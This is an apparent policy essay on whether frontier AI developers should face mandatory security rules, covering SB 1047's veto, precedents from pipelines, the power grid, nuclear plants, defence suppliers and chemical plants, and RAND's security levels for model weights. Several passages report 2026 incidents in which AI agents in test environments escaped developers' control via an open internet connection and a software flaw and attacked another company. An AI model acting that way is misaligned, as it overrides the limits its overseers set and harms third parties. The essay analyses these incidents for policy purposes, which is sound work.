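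This near-agreement covers only some security duties. Both camps can support a duty to describe security measures or report a theft, because it is cheap and produces evidence. A duty to keep out foreign intelligence services is also process regulation by Casper and colleagues' definition, because it governs how developers work rather than what they may build. But it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and their argument relies on process regulation being cheap. An expensive security duty is justified only if r × p × H exceeds c.

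Critics of such a duty have a strong argument in the lack of precedent. Mitch and colleagues, who work at RAND and sympathise with regulation, concede that there is "little precedent" for a private AI developer's security lapse causing significant harm to society. Without a past case, nobody can check which controls would have prevented the harm. Advocates can also justify almost any expense by assuming a large enough disaster. If H were $10 trillion in the example above, the rule would be worth its cost at any p above 0.01%.

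A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, though. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time. If the yearly chance of a major AI incident were 10%, five years would pass without one 59% of the time, so five years without one would do little to distinguish a 10% yearly risk from a 0.1% risk.

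That reply doesn't support the higher figure either. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of what a stolen model could do. The California report noted, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Such a test gives lawmakers some idea of H before an incident, though a high score in virology doesn't show that a stolen model would lead to an epidemic.

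### Immature standards, small firms and foreign rivals

People who accept the risk may still doubt that anyone knows how to write the rule. In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California told Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). A law that locks in immature methods could make companies spend money on the wrong controls for years and leave their engineers less time for better ones.

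The failures of 2026 weaken this objection to rules on basic security. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames them on faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. This explanation fits Anthropic's case, an open internet connection, well. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents there exploited a software flaw, but requiring a company to isolate its package store or stop a test after an alert takes no new science. The objection is much stronger against a rule requiring protection from the most capable states, which no developer has yet achieved.

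Security rules may also force small companies out of the market, because they can't spread the price of a security team over billions of dollars in revenue as a large company can. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for American defence contractors as a significant barrier to entry. A spending threshold can protect most small firms. SB 1047's main duties would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million, according to thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, and a company that can spend that much on one model can presumably afford some security. The rule could still favour the leading companies over a challenger that has only just crossed the threshold.

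Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, told Governor Newsom in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would undermine innovation and weaken national security. If American developers slow down to meet strict standards and Chinese developers don't, China may take the lead. The most powerful models would then belong to companies that American security rules can't reach.

Supporters of security duties respond that such rules would protect the American lead. Harjas (2026) argues in a blog post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, that a lead is worth little if a foreign state can steal the model that created it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly want Washington to treat developers' security as a national security matter rather than a private business decision. They have a point,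 because a few months' delay uses up part of a lead, while a successful theft could wipe it out overnight. But the argument works only if the rules would stop the theft, since otherwise the country could suffer both the delay and the theft.

Appealing to national security can also make a weak proposal sound strong. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, cautions that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Anyone who cites security to support a rule still has to estimate how much of a burden the rule would impose and how much risk it would remove.

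### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have been the first AI safety law in the United States. According to Mission Local, it would have required the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to be able to shut their models down. They would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

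Opponents called the danger imaginary. The eight members of Congress wrote that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks". The industry group Chamber of Progress compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024). A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. This objection may have merit against the rest of the bill, but it is a poor argument against security duties, because California's laws on misuse can't reach a foreign spy who steals a model and only the developer is in a position to prevent the theft.

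In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected the bill because it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their capabilities were heading. He also feared that it would give the public a false sense of security by covering only large, expensive models. That objection has some force against a rule about what models may do, since small models can be dangerous too, but less against a rule about theft, because the largest models are usually the ones most worth stealing.

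Wiener replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary promises. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had led the congressional opposition, praised the veto and said any rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*). A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which focuses on transparency.

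After the Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong", and that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, also called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake, arguing that nobody in national security waits for an attack before deciding how to respond. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought SB 1047 would have started California on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent such losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

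Wiener is partly right. In 2024, people could still dismiss the idea of AI agents escaping a developer's control and attacking another company as science fiction, and by July 2026 it had happened. But the members of Congress had called existential risks hypothetical, and this attack killed nobody and crippled no infrastructure. The attack makes the worst outcomes more plausible, though it doesn't show how likely they are.

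It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had no firm rule about when staff must stop a test. But the bill would have let companies choose their own safety protocols, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed its audit. The audits were more likely to have given the state its own source of information than to have prevented the attack. In the 22 months between the veto and the attack, the public learned a lot about what models could do but little about how well developers guarded them.

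Newsom's office defended the veto by pointing to SB 53, which it said the state designed to be updated as threats change. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, another signer of the 2024 letter, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still prefers federal regulation, through a new AI Safety Institute. Most of the other signers declined to comment or didn't reply.

OpenAI has changed its position the most. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After the attack, they called for a stronger SB 53, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to enact safety and security requirements and to make frontier developers secure the systems they control. OpenAI has good reason to sound cooperative while it faces investigations, and a general call for rules commits it to very little. But its change of position makes it harder for other developers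 to argue that binding security duties must wait for a catastrophe.

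## How mandatory security rules began and worked in other industries

Lawmakers and regulators in other industries have also had to decide whether to set security rules before or after a disaster. Mitch and colleagues compared American examples of both to find lessons for AI. They count seven sets of rules in their text but list eight in their table. The emergency rules that followed a 2021 attack on a fuel pipeline are a ninth set. In the table below, a year in brackets is the date of the latest account.

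| Industry and rules | Before or after a serious failure | What the rules require | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Before, for fear of theft or sabotage | A site plan that meets 18 security standards | Federal inspectors | Expired July 2023 |
| Power grid (NERC CIP) | After major blackouts, but before a cyber disaster | Ten security standards | The industry body NERC and a federal regulator | In force (2025) |
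| Nuclear plants | Before, for fear of a radioactive release | Security measures as a condition of the licence | Federal inspectors | In force (2025) |
| Classified contractors (NISP) | No single failure; protects state secrets | Detailed procedures for handling secrets | A defence security agency | In force (2025) |
| Defence suppliers (DFARS clause 7012, CMMC) | No single failure; audits in 2019 led to stricter checks | 110 controls for sensitive unclassified data | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Clause in force; outside assessments suspended July 2026 |
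| Federal cloud services (FedRAMP) | No single failure; protects government data | Controls that get stricter as the possible harm grows | Outside assessors and automated scans | In force (2025) |
| Health data (HIPAA) | As records became digital and thefts spread | Safeguards based on a risk assessment | Federal health department | In force (2025) |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | After widespread card fraud | 12 security requirements | Outside assessors and automated scans | In force (2025) |
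| Pipelines (TSA directives) | After the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 | A plan to reach set security outcomes | Transportation Security Administration | Temporary; permanent rule still a proposal (June 2026) |

The reasons for these rules differ. Companies that run the power grid or handle card payments depend on each other, so one careless company can harm all the others. A chemical plant can harm people who have nothing to do with it, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant. In defence contracting and federal cloud services, the government wanted to protect its own data, and it could refuse to do business with any company that didn't comply.

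The program for classified contractors, NISP, dates from a 1993 executive order. A company that breaks its rules can lose its clearance and therefore the right to do classified work, and a person who deliberately leaks secrets can go to prison. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that NISP's precise rules were easier to follow than vague ones. FedRAMP, the program for cloud services, has had trouble keeping up with demand. Approvals took so long that some federal agencies used unapproved services.

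### Pipelines: a rule written in a hurry

Colonial Pipeline supplies fuel to the eastern United States through 5,500 miles of pipe. In May 2021, criminals attacked its business computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut off deliveries for six days, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022), and drivers queued for petrol.

The federal government had no binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines at the time, but it had the power to write them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) traces that power to laws passed in 2001 and 2007. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had chosen to publish voluntary guidelines instead, and it didn't track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In 2019, the Government Accountability Office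 (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that TSA's plan for responding to pipeline incidents dated from 2010 and didn't account for newer cyber threats. TSA still hadn't fully fixed this when the attack happened.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on May 28, about three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government, compare their security with TSA's guidelines and plan how to close the gaps. A second directive followed on July 20, ordering specific technical measures against ransomware and other known threats. TSA kept the details of those measures secret.

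TSA could act this quickly because it used an emergency power. The law, quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, lets the agency issue a directive without public notice, a comment period or a cost-benefit analysis if it decides that the directive is needed immediately to protect transport security. A regulator would normally use those steps to find out if a requirement doesn't work.

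Pipeline trade associations complained that TSA had not consulted them properly on its cybersecurity directive. They also said the measures were too rigid for companies with such different systems and might interfere with running a pipeline. TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures. Its cybersecurity team could not keep up with them, according to a Politico report relayed by SecurityWeek. Robert M. Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, said TSA had "screwed this up", and an executive at another security company, SynSaber, called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords", as quoted in The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*.

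Security companies' views call for some caution, because these companies sell to pipeline operators and have reason to take their side. TSA said that no operator had notified it of a disruption caused by the directive. So the harm the industry feared doesn't seem to have happened, perhaps because so many operators asked for alternatives. The clearer problem was that TSA's few specialists spent their time on paperwork when they could have been checking pipelines.

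In July 2022, TSA rewrote the second directive. TSA (2022) said the new version focused on performance-based measures instead of prescriptive ones. Operators now had to submit a plan for reaching a set of outcomes, such as separating the networks that run the pipeline from office networks, keeping intruders out of critical systems and monitoring those systems continuously. TSA also made the text public. It left the first directive almost unchanged, except that it narrowed the definition of an incident and gave companies 24 hours instead of 12 to report one.

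This difference matters for anyone planning to write AI rules after a disaster. A regulator can, within weeks, order companies to name a responsible person and report incidents, since these duties don't depend on how each company's systems work. The technical measures took another year to get right, during the period when the danger was most obvious.

The attack led quickly to temporary directives, but a permanent rule has taken far longer. The directives expire unless TSA renews them. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) describes a version that took effect in May 2025. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent replacement that would cover 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators. It would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year per operator. In June 2026, more than five years after the attack, the rule still wasn't final.

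### The power grid and nuclear plants: rules before a cyber disaster

The power industry got its cybersecurity rules at a much earlier stage of the threat, but blackouts helped bring them about. In 1965, a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up NERC, which wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and NERC itself asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

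The 2005 law defined reliability standards to include cybersecurity, although no cyberattack had caused the blackouts. Robb (2019), then NERC's chief executive, told Congress that it had shown "foresight" in anticipating the risk. Robb had an obvious interest in flattering Congress, but lawmakers did act early. The blackouts gave them a reason to pass a law, and they used it to cover a related danger that had not yet done any damage.

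The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also acted before a disaster. Its 2009 cybersecurity rule required plants to protect computers important to safety and security against attackers up to a defined strength, known as the design basis threat. Plant operators had to write a cybersecurity plan for the NRC's approval and then carry it out in stages over several years. No cyberattack had caused a release of radiation, but there had been a warning. In 2003, a computer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and disabled a safety monitoring system for almost five hours, while the reactor was already shut down.

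Nuclear security rules differed from pipeline rules mostly in timing. The NRC publishes proposed rules for comment and estimates their costs and benefits before adopting them, so nuclear operators could object to a draft, while pipeline operators had to object to a directive already in force. The comparison can't prove that early rules give better security, because nuclear plants also had a stronger regulator and a longer history of strict rules.

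Acting early doesn't guarantee a good rule either. In 2019, GAO found that the grid standards didn't fully cover the leading federal guidance on cybersecurity, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) explains that the threshold for full compliance also rested on an analysis that ignored coordinated attacks. An attack on several small power stations in different parts of the country could do as much damage as an attack on a large one, even if none of them was large enough to fall under all the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, agreed to look at both problems, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

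FERC has run its own audits of the grid standards since fiscal year 2016, in addition to the checks by NERC and its regional bodies. The 2018 audits found that companies met most of the mandatory requirements, with some possible violations (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Releases 2018 CIP Reliability Standards Audit Report*, 2019). FERC (2019) reported much the same a year later. These results are better than those auditors found in health care or defence, but outsiders can't examine them closely because the audits are secret.

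At least one company did much worse. In January 2019, NERC sent FERC a 250-page notice listing 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards by a single unnamed company. In its *NERC Coverup Investigation Report*, the campaign group Secure the Grid accuses NERC of misusing secrecy rules to protect violators from criticism, even after they have fixed the problem. There is good reason to hide a weakness that an attacker could still use, but much less reason to hide the company's name once it has fixed the weakness. Hiding the name denies customers and investors a chance to put pressure on the company.

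### Defence suppliers: from self-assessment to outside checks and back

American defence suppliers have had a binding security standard for years, but the government has struggled to check whether they meet it. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect sensitive military information and report cyber incidents. The NIST standard they must follow has 110 requirements. At first, the Department of Defense let suppliers certify their own compliance.

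In 2019, the department's inspector general audited a sample of suppliers and found that they didn't consistently apply the required controls. The problems included missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and poor handling of known software flaws. The suppliers' contracts required these basic measures. The department responded by planning independent assessments under a program called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Many suppliers would have to pass one before winning a contract.

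The department set up the program in 2019 and later cut it from five levels to three, but its rule didn't take effect until November 10, 2025. For the first year, suppliers would only assess themselves. Outside assessments for companies handling sensitive information were due to start on November 10, 2026.

The Department of War (the Pentagon) suspended the phase 2 requirements of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) on July 13, 2026, before they took effect. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion, and government research suggesting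 that many companies would leave the defence industry.

The program also had too few assessors. It had only about 100 approved assessors in May 2026, while experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought it needed thousands. A shortage like that lengthens queues and raises prices, which adds to the cost problem. Officials gave the shortage as one reason for the suspension, according to SecurityWeek.

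The suspension removed checks but left the security duties in place. The law firm Troutman's article *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that suppliers must still meet the NIST standard and report incidents. Most now assess themselves again, and government assessors visit selected companies. The suspension also covers Level 3, the top level, which SecurityWeek describes as protection against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient attackers who often work for a state.

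The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half of them supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the responses came from companies that would have had to pay for the program, so they are better evidence of its popularity than of its value. Davies also criticised the program for judging security at a single point in time. Any certificate has this weakness, and so does the replacement, under which companies that handle sensitive information now assess themselves every three years and confirm each year that they still comply.

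Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. By late October, the task force reviewing the program had outlined some short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the outside assessments remained on hold.

CMMC's critics have a strong case about cost, but the 2019 audit is also strong evidence against relying on self-assessment. The department tried to apply independent checks to a huge number of companies of very different sizes without first making sure there were enough assessors. It might have done better to start with the suppliers whose data would be most valuable to a foreign state.

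### Chemical plants: a rule that expired

The chemical rules, CFATS, are the clearest example on the list of a preventive rule. The government adopted them without waiting for a terrorist attack on an American chemical plant, because it was already clear that one would be a disaster. Sites that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals had to report them to the government. Those that officials judged to be high-risk then had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan covering 18 standards, such as preventing theft, controlling access and protecting computers.

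Each site chose its own measures to meet the standards. A factory might build a fence, while a university might lock one laboratory. Inspectors reviewed each site's plan and worked with the site to improve it. This flexibility helped with physical security, but the written guidance on cybersecurity became outdated. The government hadn't reviewed or updated it in more than a decade, according to a GAO review cited by Mitch and colleagues, and some sites found that it no longer applied to them.

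The program expired on July 28, 2023, because Congress had not renewed it. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked a vote just before the summer break, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul complained about the burden on businesses. Other members had raised doubts about the program's effectiveness, its cost and its overlap with other rules (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

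The expiration freed about 3,300 high-risk chemical sites from the rules, according to a government count quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). The agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could no longer inspect the sites or enforce their security plans (CISA, *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*). It could only offer voluntary help and encourage sites to keep their security measures. Checks of names against terrorist watch lists also stopped. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, said that each day without renewal created "greater and greater risk" (Bloomberg Law, *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). In November 2023, Murray (2023), the CISA official responsible for chemical security, was still waiting for Congress to act.

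Two of the chemical industry's main trade groups, the American Chemistry Council and the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, supported reinstating the rules, according to 3E, a company that advises on chemical compliance. Sites that had already paid for fences and guards had little to gain from the lapse and might lose business to competitors who now spent less. Mitch and colleagues still listed the program as unenforceable in 2025.

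An expiry date makes a rule easier to correct, which is useful when nobody is sure of the risk. But it also lets a few opponents end the rule by blocking its renewal, without winning a vote on its merits. Lawmakers can get most of the benefit by requiring a review on a fixed date and leaving the rule in force until they decide otherwise.

### Whether the rules reduce breaches

None of these histories shows how many attacks the rules prevented. Researchers would need to know how many breaches the same companies would have suffered without the rules. Most of the existing evidence is instead about whether companies comply.

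Health care has the best-known audit results. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires more than a million providers, insurers and related businesses to protect patients' records. At first, the federal health department relied mainly on these organisations' self-assessments and rarely audited any of them without a complaint or a reported breach. When it began checking a sample, it found many lacked basic safeguards. In its 2016 and 2017 audits, only 14% of the audited providers and insurers had largely met the duty to analyse risks to their electronic records.

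An audit like this can show that self-assessment misses a lot, but not what the rule achieved, because it has no comparison group. Without the rule, perhaps only 5% of these organisations would have done a proper risk analysis, or perhaps 14% still would have. The inspector general's audit of defence suppliers and FERC's audits of power companies have the same limit.

Comparing the number of breaches before and after a rule takes effect doesn't reliably show whether the rule worked, because other things change too. Reported health data breaches rose sharply between 2010 and 2023, but over those years hospitals moved more records onto computers and criminals found more ways to make money from them. Laws that require companies to report breaches also bring more of them to light. Suppose breaches at regulated companies rise from 100 to 150 a year while breaches at similar unregulated companies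 double. Without the rule, the regulated companies might have had 200 breaches a year, so the rule may have prevented about 50 a year even though the count rose.

Weak enforcement makes the health figures even harder to interpret. The department's investigative staff shrank by 30% over the same period and at one point numbered 60, while complaints and incidents increased. Poor results might mean that the required safeguards don't work, or only that few organisations expected anyone to check compliance.

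Payment cards offer better evidence about the checkers themselves. The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, relies partly on automated scanners that look for known flaws in a merchant's website. In 2020, the computer scientists Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao published a test of six scanning services. They built an online shop with deliberate flaws and had the services scan it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and some issued certificates to the shop while it still had serious flaws. Because the researchers knew which flaws were present, they could identify the scanners' mistakes. The test is good evidence that a certificate can be wrong, but it did not measure how many thefts the standard has prevented.

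Some companies have suffered breaches after passing an assessment. Target, a large American retailer, said that it was certified under the card standard in September 2013. Over the next three months, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it. The case reflects badly on the assessors, but one breach doesn't show that certification is useless.

To judge whether certification prevents breaches, a researcher would need the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies. Even a large difference between those rates might not show that certification works. If 1% of certified companies and 4% of the others suffer a breach, the standard might have prevented breaches, or careful companies might be more likely to get certified. Insurers' claims data has the same problem, since a company that installs one recommended control has often taken other sensible precautions.

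When the chemical program ended, thousands of sites lost the same rule on the same day. Researchers could have compared the sites' security before and after, but CISA's inspections, which were the main way of finding out how secure the sites were, ended too. To learn from a rule's expiry, lawmakers would have to keep funding inspections.

The evidence suggests that companies often claim to comply when they don't, and that independent checks find many of the gaps. Closing those gaps probably prevents some breaches, since attackers use stolen passwords and unfixed software flaws, but nobody has measured how many.

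### What carries over to frontier AI developers

The case for independent checks also applies well to frontier AI. Health care providers and defence suppliers overstated their own security, even with a legal duty or a contract at stake, and there's little reason to expect AI companies to judge themselves more objectively. Checks would also be easier to carry out. The health department has to oversee more than a million organisations, and the Pentagon's program would have needed thousands of assessors. A frontier AI regulator would be closer to the NRC's situation, with only a handful of companies to visit, and could know each in detail.

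It would still need people who can tell whether a foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights. An inspector who can confirm that a supplier uses multifactor authentication may not be able to judge that. Such people are rare, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The pipeline directives showed how easily industry requests can overwhelm a small team of specialists.

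Complaints about the effect on small businesses did much to stop CMMC, but they have less force for frontier AI developers because a spending threshold can exempt most small firms. A threshold would still create the same problem as in the power grid. A rule that covered only the largest developers could miss a supplier or smaller company that holds copies of the same secrets, and an attacker would look for the easiest way in.

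The government's power as a customer may be limited. Contractors accept strict security rules to get classified work, and they can avoid the rules by giving up that work. A developer with many private customers could decide that federal contracts aren't worth the trouble. A rule meant to protect the public from a stolen model would need to apply whether or not the developer sells to the government, as the nuclear rules apply to every reactor.

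We can also learn little from most of these regimes about stopping a determined state. The card standard is aimed at fraud, and a power company or hospital can meet its obligations without being able to keep out the best foreign hackers. The program for classified contractors is more relevant because it is meant to stop foreign spies. But a contractor can keep secret documents on isolated computers and give access only to people with a clearance. An AI developer can't restrict its model's weights that way, because it has to run the model for millions of customers while its researchers keep changing it.

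Recovery is also harder in AI. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a utility can restore power, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The nuclear and chemical rules are better precedents here because regulators wrote them on the assumption that even one successful attack might be too many.

It is harder to find a precedent for AI's pace of change. Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without an update. AI developers' systems can become unrecognizable in one or two years, and attackers' tools are improving just as quickly. A list of controls written for frontier developers in 2026 would probably need revision before a program like CMMC had finished its first phase.

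The small number of companies also makes it almost impossible to measure a rule's effect by counting thefts. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 10% chance a year of losing a model, and a rule cuts that to 5%. Over ten years, the chance of exactly three thefts would be about 14% without the rule and 22% with it. Three thefts would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rule had worked, even if every theft came to light. A regulator that wanted to know sooner would have to test the defences directly, for example by hiring people to try to steal a model.

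## Security levels and controls for protecting model weights

Before a regulator can hire people to try to steal a model, it has to decide how skilled they should be and how much they can spend. Defences that keep out a lone hacker may do little against a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 security levels are based on these differences between attackers. Other guides have since used these levels. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), for example, refers developers to them and recommends general NIST cybersecurity standards as a baseline for unreleased weights.

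RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also studied published cases of hacking and espionage. The framework covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a company that follows it still needs other protection against sabotage and the theft of research secrets.

### How attackers could reach the weights

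RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker get hold of a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the company hasn't fixed |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in a security product |
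| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a computer's electronics |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

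Attackers have already used most of these methods somewhere. RAND listed a method if it found evidence of a real case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or, for a new kind of attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others, such as the military takeover of a data centre, are beyond any private group.

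A thief needs only one route to the weights, so a company can't make up for careless hiring with a better firewall. Likewise, if a researcher leaves a copy on a poorly protected server, guarding the original well does little to prevent theft.

The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to carry out each method against an ordinary technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and 5 meant more than 80%. Getting a trained agent hired by the company, for example, scored 1 for criminal syndicates, 3 for a typical state operation and 5 for a state's top-priority operation.

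RAND used these scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method it counters. Defences aimed at planted employees therefore belong at SL4, although the background checks at SL3 might catch a few. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every attacker below the level of a state, so a company that worries only about criminals might never have considered them.

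### Five classes of attacker

RAND defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources each can put into a single operation. The budget for each class is an upper limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in their 2026 work on research secrets.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
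| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state hacking group |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

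RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill but can already log in to systems that a gang would spend months trying to reach.

The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, describe operations rather than countries. A leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer has to consider how much a state wants its model as well as what the state can do. The budgets also overstate what an attack costs a state, because an intelligence agency can reuse its existing hacking tools and trained agents on a new target at little extra cost.

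### What each level adds

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND didn't estimate the dollar cost of any level, but described the staff a company would need and how its work would suffer.

SL1 should stop amateurs. A company at this level encrypts its weights, records who opens them and gives access only to the groups of employees who need it. Staff need a second proof of identity to log in to sensitive systems. The company usually installs software updates within two weeks and checks its own systems for weaknesses at least once a year. These measures are common, and a company gets many of them by using modern equipment and a large cloud provider.

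At SL2, the company should also be able to stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and tracks copies. Employees who work with the weights log in with physical security keys. An outside firm has to test the system before the company can consider it secure, and a team is on call at all hours to respond to break-ins. Most of the work at this level is applying familiar measures everywhere. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

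SL3 is meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates. The main change is that even authorised employees can no longer simply open the weights and copy them. They work through software that lets them run or train the model but makes copying difficult, or they use a sealed room that no storage device can enter or leave. RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 work directly with the weights in an isolated room, and 20 make copies. No outside service gets access to the weights.

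The company also keeps the weights on dedicated machines behind at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints. Guards search the building for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. Every employee gets a background check, and those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team tries to break in, using the system's code and an employee's login. The company must also have two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

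These measures take time and staff. A security review can significantly delay any sensitive action, and many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work conflict with the rules because they need full access to the weights. RAND recommended a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. SL3 also includes the NIST standard for American defence suppliers, which many of those suppliers have struggled to meet.

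SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading states. The company stores its weights on physically separate systems and uses hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to limit how much data can leave. It uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. It sends activity logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who takes over several employees' computers can't push it through overnight.

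Phones and laptops are not allowed near the protected systems. Employees with direct access to the weights go through a reliability program similar to the one for people who handle American nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, in case one is working for a foreign state. A program inside the protected area constantly tries to send data out, to check that the isolation works. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

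RAND recommended a security team of about 100 people or more at SL4. For a developer with 5,000 employees, the 5% rule at SL3 already requires 250, so a large company needs a more experienced team at SL4 rather than a larger one. At least ten members need to have dealt firsthand with state-level attackers. The team can also veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. RAND expected SL4 to require far bigger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and it doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the necessary isolation.

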